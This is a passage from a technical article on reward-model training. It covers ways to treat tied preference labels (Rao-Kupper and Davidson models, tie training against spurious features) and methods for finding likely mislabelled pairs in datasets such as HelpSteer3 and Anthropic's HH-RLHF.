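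The two simplest options are to label the pair 0.5 or to discard it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used 0.5 when people judged two clips of behaviour equally good, and discarded the pair when people couldn't compare them. OpenAI also used 0.5 for ties when it trained the reward model for WebGPT. Meta instead filtered out pairs with similar responses before training the reward model for Llama 3.

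With a label of 0.5, the loss for a pair with margin m is

−½ · log σ(m) − ½ · log σ(−m)

Software that accepts only a chosen and a rejected response can't express a tie directly. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* (2025), which prepares HelpSteer3 for DPO, uses the first response in a tied pair as both the chosen and the rejected one. The margin is then zero whatever the model's weights are, so the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair.

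This amounts to dropping the tie, except that the computer still has to process the pair, and each tie counts as a constant loss of 0.69 in the reported average. If a fifth of the pairs are ties and the average loss on the others is 0.50, the reported average is 0.54. A developer who wants to drop ties should remove them from the file instead. A developer who wants the model to learn from them can include each pair twice, once with each response as the chosen one, and give both copies half the normal weight.

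### How ties change the score gap

Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A and B. Forty prefer A, 20 prefer B, and 40 declare a tie. How much higher should A's score be than B's?

Suppose that in 100 comparisons, response A wins 40, response B wins 20 and 40 are ties. If the developer drops the ties, the odds are 2 to 1 in A's favor and the score gap is ln 2, or 0.69. A label of 0.5 gives each response half a win per tie, which makes the totals 60 and 40 and the gap ln 1.5, or 0.41. Wainer (2022) says in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* that people also commonly count a tie as a full win for both sides. The totals are then 80 and 60, and the gap falls to 0.29. This happens in a preference dataset if the developer includes each tied pair twice, once with each response marked as chosen, and forgets to halve the weight of each copy.

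Statisticians have extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties in two main ways. Let a and b be the strengths of the two responses, which are the exponentials of their scores. In the model that P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published in 1967, the probabilities are

P(A wins) = a / (a + θb)

P(B wins) = b / (b + θa)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) · ab / ( (a + θb)(b + θa) )

The parameter θ is at least 1, and a larger value means more ties. In one interpretation, annotators name a winner only if they perceive a difference greater than ln θ. With θ = 1 there are no ties, and the formulas reduce to the Bradley-Terry model.

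In the example, the odds that A wins, rather than loses or ties, are 40 to 60, and the model sets them equal to a/(θb). The odds that B wins are 20 to 80, which the model sets equal to b/(θa). Dividing the first equation by the second gives (a/b)² = 8/3, so a/b is 1.63 and the gap is 0.49. Multiplying the two equations gives θ = √6, or 2.45.

Roger Davidson's model from 1970 makes the three probabilities proportional to simpler terms:

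P(A wins) : P(B wins) : P(tie) = a : b : δ · √(ab)

Here δ sets how common ties are. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, point out that among comparisons that aren't tied, A wins with probability a/(a + b), as in the Bradley-Terry model. The gap in the example is therefore ln 2 again, and δ is √2.

| Treatment of the 40 ties | Gap between A and B |
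|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.69 |
| Label them 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Count a full win for both | 0.29 |
| Fit the Rao-Kupper model | 0.49 |
| Fit the Davidson model | 0.69 |

Dropping ties is therefore unbiased if Davidson's model describes the annotators, but exaggerates the gap if the Rao-Kupper model does. Labels of 0.5 make the gap too small under either model. The size of these errors depends on t, the probability of a tie between two equally good responses, which is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1) in the Rao-Kupper model and δ/(2 + δ) in Davidson's. For small gaps, the formulas imply that the learned gap is the true gap multiplied by these factors:

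| Treatment | If Rao-Kupper is right | If Davidson is right |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 1 + t | 1 |
| Label ties 0.5 | 1 − t² | 1 − t |

In the example, t is about 0.42 under the first model and 0.41 under the second. When few pairs are tied, all the factors are close to 1 and the choice hardly matters.

Votes alone will rarely show which model is right. If θ and δ stay the same and A wins 80 of 100 comparisons with a much weaker response, the Rao-Kupper model predicts 16 ties and 4 losses, while Davidson's predicts 18 ties and 2 losses. A hundred votes are too few to tell these predictions apart, yet the estimated gap between the responses is 2.28 under Rao-Kupper and 3.68 under Davidson.

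A reward model can tolerate some error in the gaps between its scores. Every way of handling ties in the example ranks A above B. Firth and colleagues note that when all players in a tournament face each other equally often, Davidson's model ranks them in the same order as a table that gives two points for a win and one for a tie. Counting ties as half-wins can therefore produce the right order even if the gaps are wrong.

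If every score gap grows by 40%, the effect on reinforcement learning is the same as dividing the penalty weight β by 1.4, and developers tune β anyway. Differences between domains are harder to correct. Labels of 0.5 would shrink score gaps more in the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference, which has many near-ties, than in the other parts, so reinforcement learning would respond less to the same difference in quality on multilingual prompts. Dropping the ties would avoid much of this shrinkage but would reduce the share of multilingual pairs in the mix.

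### Experiments with a third outcome

Liu and colleagues study what happens when annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model but have to pick a winner every time. If they split their ties at random, a Bradley-Terry model with unlimited data learns the gap

Δ + log( (2θ + (1 + θ²) · e^(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ · e^(−Δ)) )

where Δ is the true gap. The second term always has the opposite sign to Δ, so the learned gap is too small. In the example it turns 0.49 into 0.41, the same result as a label of 0.5, because a random split gives each side half of the ties on average. The theorem is about splitting ties and doesn't apply to dropping them.

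Their experiments offer only modest support for modelling ties as a third outcome. In a simulation with a known reward function, a Rao-Kupper reward model estimated the true reward gaps with a smaller average error than a Bradley-Terry model, but the difference was only 0.02 to 0.04.

They then used DPO on Anthropic's preference pairs, correcting each margin to try to remove the bias. Test accuracy rose from 53.3% to 60.4% for a model with 160 million parameters. This may be weak evidence about larger models, since the uncorrected model was barely better than guessing. With 2.8 billion parameters, the corrected model's responses won 55.8% of comparisons according to one language-model judge and 53.7% according to another, counting only clear wins and losses.

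A more direct test required labelled ties, but the researchers had no human-labelled dataset that included any, so they asked two language models whether the responses in each of Anthropic's more than 160,000 pairs were equally good. Llama 3 labelled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2 labelled 3,553, about 0.5% and 2% of the total, so the two models evidently applied quite different standards. The researchers set θ to 5, which implies that two equally good responses tie two-thirds of the time, and that is hard to reconcile with so few ties.

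The advantage of the Rao-Kupper version over ordinary DPO grew with the share of ties in the training data and was clearest when the data consisted entirely of ties. But a model in DPO normally starts out identical to its reference model, so every margin is zero, which is already the best value for a tie. A Rao-Kupper model trained only on ties should therefore have stayed where it started. Its advantage suggests that training on arbitrary labels makes a model worse, which is a reason to drop ties rather than guess a winner, but it isn't evidence that the model learned anything from the ties.

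### Graded preference labels

Many datasets grade how much better one response is than the other, with a tie as the middle grade. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 use seven grades, from −3 to +3. *Beyond Binary Preferences* treats each grade as a range of score margins. The reward model learns the boundaries between grades along with the scores, so nobody has to decide in advance what margin corresponds to "slightly better".

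Let m be the score of the first response minus that of the second, and let ζ₁ and ζ₋₁ be the boundaries of the middle grade. The probability of a tie is

P(tie) = σ(ζ₁ − m) − σ(ζ₋₁ − m)

The other grades have similar formulas with their own boundaries. If the scale is symmetric and has only one grade on each side of the tie, this is the Rao-Kupper model with ζ₁ = ln θ. In the earlier example, the middle grade would run from −0.90 to 0.90.

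If the model has placed every training pair in the right interval, doubling all the scores and boundaries lowers the loss further, so both would grow without limit unless training penalizes large boundaries.

The experiments compare learned boundaries with three simpler ways to use the grades. One requires a larger margin for a stronger preference, another gives strong preferences more weight in the loss, and the third converts grades to soft labels that range, for example, from 0.65 to 0.95. The table compares the best of these three with the symmetric version of the learned boundaries.

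| Base model and training data | RewardBench: best simple method | RewardBench: learned boundaries | RM-Bench: best simple method | RM-Bench: learned boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 80.2% | 84.3% | 65.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 80.0% | 77.9% | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 80.7% | 76.8% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 80.5% | 80.7% | 67.3% | 67.6% |
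| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 75.6% | 74.9% | 62.0% | 60.1% |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 73.0% | 76.4% | 60.9% | 61.5% |

Learned boundaries did better than the best simple method in 7 of the 12 comparisons. This is a demanding test, because the best simple method was chosen after the fact and varied from row to row. Still, the results are too mixed for a developer to expect a reliable gain in accuracy.

The method does predict the strength of preferences better. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, its predictions were within one grade of the annotators' label 72.5% of the time. Reward models trained with the simple methods, with boundaries fitted afterwards, reached at most 48.7%.

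Its mistakes also had smaller margins. The Llama model trained on HelpSteer2 made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for a standard Bradley-Terry model, and the average margin on those errors fell from 3.83 to 0.50. Part of the drop in margin may come from the penalty on the boundaries, which probably compresses all the scores. Dividing each model's margins by their typical size would make the comparison fairer.

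None of these experiments leaves out the middle grade, so they don't show how much of any gain comes from the ties. If a dataset already has grades, learned boundaries are a sensible way to use its ties without choosing a separate rule for them.

### What a reward model can learn from ties

Dropping ties discards information. An ordinary pair always pushes the margin up, but a tie with a label of 0.5 pulls it back towards zero from either side. The derivative of its loss with respect to the margin is

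σ(m) − ½

which is zero only when m is zero.

People might find two versions of a recipe equally good, one written as a numbered list and the other as a paragraph. If the reward model scores the list 2 points higher, σ(2) is 0.88 and the derivative is 0.38, so training narrows the gap. Because the content is the same, training can do this only by changing how the model scores the format or something else that differs between the versions, and the model learns not to reward that difference.

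Picking the winner at random has the same effect on average as a label of 0.5. A label that favours the list widens the margin by a factor of 1 − 0.88, or 0.12, and a label that favours the paragraph narrows it by a factor of 0.88. The average is a pull of (0.88 − 0.12) / 2, or 0.38, towards zero. Random winners work with any training software, but they add noise, and a model that sees the same pair many times may memorise the label. A label of 0.5 avoids both problems.

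This is also why false ties are harmful. If an annotator overlooks a bug and calls two programs equal, a label of 0.5 trains the reward model to ignore the bug, whereas dropping the pair only loses one comparison. When annotators' votes split evenly, labeling the pair a tie can similarly train the model to ignore a difference that they all care about but judge differently.

### Adding ties on purpose

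Moya and colleagues propose tie training as a remedy for spurious features. The developer adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, and labels the winners at random. Their theory predicts how much this reduces the model's reliance on those features. In the simplest case, if ties make up a share f of the training data, the spurious weight shrinks to at most this fraction of its original size:

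(1 − f) · λ / ( (1 − f) · λ + f · s )

Here λ is the average squared difference in each spurious feature within ordinary pairs, and s is the same average within ties. With 30% ties, the fraction is 0.70 if s equals λ and 0.32 if s is five times λ. A tie therefore lowers the fraction more when its two responses differ more in the spurious features.

They tested the idea with DPO on the hotel choices described earlier. They paired hotels of nearly equal quality, then picked one at random to get the most attractive spurious attributes, such as a large lobby and a new building, and gave the other the least attractive. Ties made up 30% of the training data. In another version, the attributes in the ties still followed quality, so two nearly equal hotels also had similar lobbies and buildings.

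| Training data | Test pairs like those in training | Attributes unrelated to quality | Attributes favour the worse hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |

High-contrast ties raised accuracy under reversed correlations from 64% to 87% without changing accuracy on familiar pairs. Adding ties also added training data, but the high- and low-contrast versions had equal amounts, so the contrast itself evidently helped. Low-contrast ties still produced more than half of the gain, which Moya and colleagues attribute to the random labels and small quality differences acting as a weak general regularizer.

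In a separate experiment with five random seeds, accuracy under reversed correlations rose by 11.4 points when 10% of the training pairs were ties. This was about half the 22.3-point gain when 50% were ties.

The evidence for reward models themselves comes from small simulations. The neural network's accuracy had levelled off at about 25% when the spurious features pointed to the wrong response. Making ties a quarter of the training data raised it to about 70% if the dataset was large enough. Ties made little difference in small datasets, where most errors came from having too few examples.

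### Which ties help most

*Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026) examines how to choose ties when there are more than the developer wants to train on. If a reward model already assigns equal scores to two tied responses, the pair produces no gradient, so training on it doesn't change the model. The method therefore trains a model on the ordinary pairs first, uses it to calculate the margin on every available tie, and keeps the ties with the largest margins in either direction. It then trains a new model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

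Under simplifying assumptions about how the responses in the ties differ, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to m · tanh(m/2), where m is its margin. A tie with a margin of 2 therefore has about twelve times the expected benefit of one with a margin of 0.5. The actual benefit also depends on how the features interact, and some ties make the model rely more on spurious features. Another method estimates this effect for each tie and takes more computation, but in most of the experiments it did only about as well as using the margins.

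The main tests again used DPO, with a pool of 2,000 ties and a one-billion-parameter language model. One task was a new version of the hotel choices. In the other, safe responses usually contained more copies of an emoji than unsafe ones. The table shows accuracy when these correlations were reversed.

| Ties added | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| 500 chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 with the largest margins | 92.1% | 68.4% |
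| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 75.5% |

The model trained without ties reached only 30.5% on hotels. In a simulation with a small neural reward model, choosing 500 ties by margin gave about 7.5 points more than choosing them at random.

Like balancing for length, removing reliance on a feature can lower accuracy on familiar data. With all 2,000 ties, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 92.6% on emoji pairs like those in training, but it didn't fall on hotels.

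Results depend on when the ties enter training. On hotels under reversed correlations, a model trained on the ordinary pairs first and then on all the ties scored 80.2%, while a new model trained on everything together scored 95.3%. With only 100 ties, continuing from the trained model worked better, scoring 67.3% against 55.9% for a new model.

All these results depend on knowing that the ties are real. The researchers took a preferred response and changed only spurious attributes, such as the size of a hotel's lobby or the number of emojis, so any large margin had to be a mistake by the model. When an annotator has declared a tie, a large margin may mean that the model correctly scored one response lower for a factual error the annotator missed. Selecting annotators' ties by margin could therefore pick out the false ones, so a second person should check them first.

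The responses in pairs that annotators mark as tied may also differ too little to be useful, for instance when both come from the same model and have the same style. Moya and colleagues and *Selective Tie Learning* both leave tests on natural preference data to future work. None of these experiments shows that ordinary annotators' ties improve a full-sized reward model.

Constructed ties have a clearer use, which is to correct a reward model's biases. If the model favours lists more than people do, the developer can rewrite some list responses as paragraphs without changing their content, ask people to confirm that the two versions are equally good, and label the pairs 0.5. The loss on these pairs is lowest when both versions get the same score, so, unlike the counterfactual pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, they don't teach the model to penalise lists.

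### Choosing a treatment

For an ordinary reward model, dropping ties is the safest default. It does little harm to the model's ranking of responses and avoids teaching the model to ignore differences that annotators overlooked. Keeping a tie makes sense when the developer has good reason to trust it or can turn it into a better pair.

| Situation | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Both responses are bad | Add a better response and form new pairs, or drop the tie |
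| The annotator was unsure | Ask someone with the right expertise, or drop the tie |
| Votes conflict because people want different things | State what the person wants in the prompt and label the pair again, or drop the tie |
| Two people independently find the responses equal | Keep the tie with a label of 0.5 |
| The responses differ only in a feature that shouldn't matter | Keep the tie with a label of 0.5, especially if the model gives it a large margin |
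| The dataset has graded labels, or the developer needs to predict ties | Learn the boundaries between grades |

A developer who constructs ties could start by making them about 10% of the training pairs, since the first 10% brought half of the total gain in the hotel experiment. The right share for a real reward model is unknown, so a version trained without the added ties would be a useful comparison.

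## Finding labels that are likely to be wrong

Annotators can record a tie if the labelling form allows one, but nothing in the data identifies a wrong label. To find wrong labels, the developer needs a second opinion on the pair, from other annotators or from a model. All the methods below compare the label with a second opinion, so they find unusual labels, which may or may not be wrong.

### Several votes on each pair

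HelpSteer3-Preference has three to five votes on each pair. The form offers six grades, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and an option for "neither response is valid". It has no grade for a tie, so a zero in the finished dataset always comes from averaging votes.

Suppose five annotators vote −3, −3, 1, 2 and 3. Wang, Zeng and colleagues turn such votes into a label in five steps:

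1. Drop the pair if anyone found neither response valid. Nobody did, so it stays.
2. Keep the three votes that are closest together. These are 1, 2 and 3.
3. Drop the pair if the three votes differ by more than 2. They differ by exactly 2, so it stays.
4. Average the three votes and round the result. This gives 2, so the second response is better.
5. Leave the pair out of reward-model training if the result is 0. It isn't, so the model trains on it.

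The final label shows a clear preference for the second response, although two of the five annotators thought the first was much better and the average of all five votes is zero.

With five votes, the third step never removes anything. The lowest three votes and the highest three can both span more than 2 points only if the middle vote is 0, which the form doesn't offer. With four votes, the step can remove a pair. If the annotator who voted 1 had skipped the task, the closest three votes would be −3, −3 and 2, and the rule would drop the pair. Adding an annotator can therefore give a contested pair a confident label.

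The fifth step removes every pair on which the three remaining votes favor different responses. Because these votes differ by no more than 2, they can favor different responses only if each is −1 or 1. Their average is then −1/3 or 1/3, which rounds to 0. In the training data, the three remaining votes on each pair therefore all favor the same response.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues calculated the dataset's agreement figures after discarding the outlying votes, which raises them. Even if five people voted at random, their three closest votes would agree well. The reported weighted Cohen's kappa is 0.890 overall, with 0.896 for the general part, 0.894 for science and mathematics, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for the multilingual part. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the weighting penalises large differences more than small ones.

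*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), the dataset's predecessor, introduced nearly the same rule and reported kappa at each stage. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw votes, and this is the figure that describes how well people agree. Trimming the votes and dropping the 10% of tasks with too wide a spread raised it to 0.843, and also removing the zeros, which made up 22% of the samples, raised it to 0.878.

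The company that supplies the annotators can also affect which pairs the rule removes. In HelpSteer3-Preference, preferences peak near 0 in the multilingual part, where the company Translated managed the annotators, and near −2 and 2 in the other parts, where Scale AI did. The company can't fully explain this difference, because Scale AI also labelled HelpSteer2-Preference, where preferences peak near 0 too. The votes that average to zero are −1 and 1, so the rule probably discards more pairs where annotators hedge.

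Averages can also show whether annotators favour a position on the screen. The mean preference in HelpSteer3-Preference is −0.003, with a standard deviation of 1.95. The code part has the largest imbalance, −0.128 in favour of the first response. That is small, but with 8,857 pairs it is about six standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be chance. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second response won 41.6% of tasks and the first 36.5%. Most of this gap came from pairs labelled "slightly better", where a habit of favouring one position would have the most influence. However, stronger models may have written the second response more often, and the averages can't distinguish this from position bias.

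### Estimating who is reliable

The HelpSteer rule treats all annotators alike. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) instead estimate how reliable each annotator is, using a method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. The method gives each annotator a table of probabilities, such as the chance of voting for the first response when the second is better. It starts with a guess at these tables and uses it to calculate the probable true label of each pair. It then updates the tables to fit those labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

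Suppose two careful annotators who are right 90% of the time prefer response A, while three careless ones who are right 55% of the time prefer B. If both responses were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

(0.9/0.1)² × (0.45/0.55)³ ≈ 44

so A is better with a probability of about 98%, even though B won the vote. The method needs to know who cast each vote, and each annotator must have labelled enough pairs that others labelled too.

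It also assumes that every pair has one true preference. Huang and colleagues describe this as a statistical device, not a claim that one answer is objectively correct. The calculation still rates people with unusual but consistent tastes as unreliable, so their votes count for less on every pair, including those where taste is irrelevant.

Even with a single annotator, you can check whether the annotator's separate ratings of the two responses contradict the choice between them. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes only pairs with logical contradictions of this kind, and keeps pairs where annotators agree on which response is better but disagree about how bad the other one is. This check rarely flags a good label, but it misses any mistake that an annotator makes in both the ratings and the choice.

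### Preference strength

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the second opinion has to come from a model. In *Secrets of RLHF Part II*, from 2024, Wang, Zheng and colleagues use the average margin of their ten reward models for this and call it preference strength. Each model had trained on Anthropic's pairs in a different random order. The researchers calculated the mean together with the standard deviation:

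μ = (1/10) · Σ mᵢ and s = √( (1/10) · Σ (mᵢ − μ)² )

where mᵢ is the margin from model i. The mean was negative for about 25% of the pairs, so the models on average preferred the rejected response even though they had trained on the opposite label. This can happen because similar pairs outweigh a single label. If most pairs teach the model to prefer a direct answer to a vague one, one pair with the opposite label won't change that.

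To check the method, the researchers sorted held-out pairs by preference strength and had GPT-4 relabel them. GPT-4's labels matched the originals for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of pairs with strength near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest strength.

They also divided the training data into ten equal groups by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the lowest two groups did worse than guessing on the validation set. Those trained on the third and fourth groups were right about half the time, and the remaining six groups were all useful for training. The group with the strongest preferences was not the best of these, probably because its pairs are too easy.

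The selection alone could produce the results for the lowest groups, so they don't prove that the labels are wrong. Pairs fall into these groups because they contradict what the models learned from the rest of the data, so a model trained only on them will tend to learn the opposite. The same would happen if the labels came from a minority of annotators with different tastes. The comparison with GPT-4 is better evidence, although GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' biases.

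The averaged models agree with about 75% of the labels, which is ordinary accuracy for a reward model. The other 25% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong, because some of the disagreements come from the models' own mistakes and many of the margins are close to zero.

A high standard deviation doesn't single out wrong labels, because the standard deviation was lowest for pairs of middling strength and rose towards both ends. For the question about studying for a test, the mean margin was −5.86 and the standard deviation was only 0.75, so the ten models agreed closely. They had all seen the same data in different orders, so their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on the order, but they could all have learned the same bias.

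In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues propose a related measure, alignment resistance, for cases where a reward model fails to follow its own training labels. The term implies that the model is at fault rather than the label, as preference strength implies, but the margin alone can't show which is at fault.

### Language-model judges

A judge from outside the dataset avoids part of this problem. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compare 13 ways of cleaning preference data. In one, GPT-4o scores both responses and flags the label if the rejected response scores higher. Yeh and Li randomize the order of the responses to reduce position bias.

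Even an accurate judge flags many correct labels when wrong ones are rare. GPT-4 was right on 86% of the pairs in RewardBench. If 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, a judge with that accuracy on both correct and wrong labels will flag 86 of the wrong ones and 126 of the 900 correct ones, so only 41% of the flagged labels will be wrong. With 95% accuracy, which is more realistic for current models on ordinary prompts, 68% of the flagged labels will be wrong.

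Judges also have biases. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that GPT-4 is known to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. If GPT-4 labelled the dataset, as it did for the widely used UltraFeedback, a judge from the same family will probably approve many of its labelling mistakes.

### Committees of reward models

Another option is to check each label against several reward models trained on other data. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, chose eight of the highest-scoring models on RewardBench and counted how many agreed with each label in Anthropic's dataset.

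| Models that agree with the label | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

A committee flags 7% of the labels when its vote must be unanimous and 26% when five votes out of eight are enough.

Three people then relabelled 40 pairs from each row and explained their choices. They could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. Among the first-row pairs where a majority overruled the original label, 64% were plain mistakes, and the other 36% involved matters of taste, different standards, or two bad responses. In one of the mistaken pairs, someone asks for date ideas other than board games. The chosen response suggests board games again, while the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together.

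Pairs with two bad responses were common in the harmlessness data. A reward model cannot reject both, so the committee's votes split over which is worse. A low vote count on these pairs may be due more to the quality of the responses than to a wrong label.

Agreement among eight models is also weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent judges. If each model wrongly rejected 20% of correct labels, independently of the others, all eight would reject the same correct label about three times in a million. Reward models often train on the same public datasets and start from similar language models, so they make the same mistakes far more often than independent models would. A committee with different training data and base models should be more useful than a larger one whose members are alike.

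### Statistical estimates of the noise rate

Statistical tools can estimate how many labels in a dataset are wrong. Cleanlab, an open-source library, compares each label with the prediction of a classifier that wasn't trained on that example. It flags the example if the classifier gives a different label a probability at least as high as its average for examples with that label. Suppose the classifier gives "good" an average probability of 70% on responses labelled good. Cleanlab would then flag a response labelled bad if the classifier gave "good" a probability of 75%.

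Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, applied Cleanlab to five public datasets:

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Examples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
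| SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) | People, on online forums | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues model a label for each response, not for each pair. The number of examples for HH-RLHF is about twice its number of pairs, which suggests that every chosen and every rejected response counts as one example. The chosen response in one pair can be worse than the rejected response in another, so a classifier that sees one response at a time can't predict such labels well even if they are all correct. The result for SHP therefore doesn't show that nearly half of the dataset is wrong.

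The three datasets with low estimates contain ratings of single responses, such as helpfulness from 0 to 4, which suit this method much better. Even for these datasets, a low estimate shows only that the labels are predictable, not that they are correct. If a language model always rates confident answers too highly, the classifier learns that pattern and Cleanlab doesn't flag the ratings.

Estimates for Anthropic's data therefore range from 7% to 39%, depending on the method:

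| Method | Share of labels flagged |
|---|---|
| All eight outside reward models disagree | 7% |
| Mean margin of ten models trained on the data is negative | about 25% |
| At least five of eight outside reward models disagree | 26% |
| Cleanlab, on single responses | 39% |

The middle two figures are close, but this doesn't confirm either of them, because the two methods may flag different pairs.

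### When the detector shares the dataset's bias

The most serious failure of these methods is that a biased detector misses errors that fit its bias and flags correct labels that don't. Suppose annotators often choose the longer response even when it contains a mistake. A reward model trained on their labels learns to prefer longer responses. When a careful annotator chooses a short, correct answer over a long, wrong one, the margin is negative and the method flags the correct label as an error. If the developer acts on these flags, the dataset becomes more biased.

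On RM-Bench, the English reward model from HelpSteer3-Preference scored a concise correct answer above a longer, more heavily formatted wrong one in only 54.9% of pairs. Used to detect wrong labels, it would have flagged 45% of these pairs if all the labels were correct and 55% if all were wrong, which is barely better than chance. Yet the same model had the highest JudgeBench score of all the standard reward models in that project.

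Noise in the labels makes this worse. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on Anthropic's pairs after randomly swapping up to half of the labels. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. At that point the labels contain no information, and the model relies on length instead. A detector is therefore likely to rely on surface features when its training data is very noisy, which is when the developer needs it most. Accuracy is a poor warning sign, because one model stayed above 61% until more than 30% of the labels had been swapped. The average margin was a better sign, because it shrank steadily as noise increased.

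Detectors from outside the dataset can have the same bias, since many were trained on labels from annotators with similar tastes. Developers can check for this by comparing the flagged pairs with the whole dataset. If the chosen response is shorter in 40% of all pairs but in 70% of the flagged ones, the detector may be flagging pairs because the chosen response is shorter. The same comparison works for lists, refusals and any other feature the developer has counted.

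The developer should also have people relabel a sample of flagged pairs and a sample of unflagged pairs, without seeing the original labels or the flags. The flagged sample shows how many flags are right, and the unflagged sample shows how many errors the detector missed. People who check facts or run the code are more useful here than people who repeat the original task, because they are less likely to make the same errors as the original labelers.

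*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large reward-model dataset whose developers relied heavily on automatic filters. It says that not all the pairs the pipeline discarded were incorrect or useless, because the language models and reward models that did the filtering have their own biases.

### Why careful annotators disagree

So far, "wrong" has meant that the label favors the worse response, but in many pairs neither response is really better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied individual votes in two datasets: MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. It counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

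The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded why people might have disagreed. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| The prompt can mean different things | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
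| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the model introduces itself as a reliable and scalable server, and in the other it shows a command prompt and waits for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request, so a vote for either response is not an error.

The percentages come from small samples, and the researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators. The researchers agreed only moderately with one another about which causes applied. Errors in a response were still a factor in up to a quarter of the cases, usually because they are hard to notice or because people weigh them differently. The study shows that most disagreement has a sensible explanation, but it doesn't show that mislabelling is rare. If all the annotators miss the same error, their votes agree and the pair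 never enters the sample.

Yeh, Tao and colleagues reached a similar result using a different approach. When their three annotators disagreed with one another about a pair, the cause was a mistake in the original label in only 2% of cases. Different thresholds for what counts as good enough accounted for 37%, different criteria for 29%, and highly subjective questions for 28%.

A margin near zero doesn't identify contested pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a detector ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random uncontested one. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 when a small margin counted as the sign of a contested pair, while guessing gives 0.5. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority label didn't help. Language-model judges also failed to identify contested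 pairs. One named a winner in 73.8% of the contested pairs in MultiPref and in 73.1% of those where people agreed.

Reward models that predict a range of scores for each response did better. One version predicts a mean and a variance and is trained on all the votes. Its AUROC was 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it was as accurate as a standard reward model. Another version predicts how many annotators would give each rating from 1 to 5, and its AUROC was 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These models can help a developer decide which pairs to show to more annotators, but they are too unreliable to separate errors from disagreements.

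### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes in general what happens when a reward model trains on such votes. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they followed.

The paper's example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose this information slightly annoys 80% of users, for whom it is worth −1, while the other 20% need it and value it at 10. The average value is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so including the information does more good than harm. But each comparison records only which response won. The answer with the information loses 80% of the time,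 so the reward model learns to score it log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, lower than the answer without it.

No label in this example is wrong, and more data would not change the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory that here means the average probability that a response beats a randomly chosen alternative. The proof assumes that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared. Developers don't collect data that way, but the example doesn't depend on this assumption. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't record how much each person cares.

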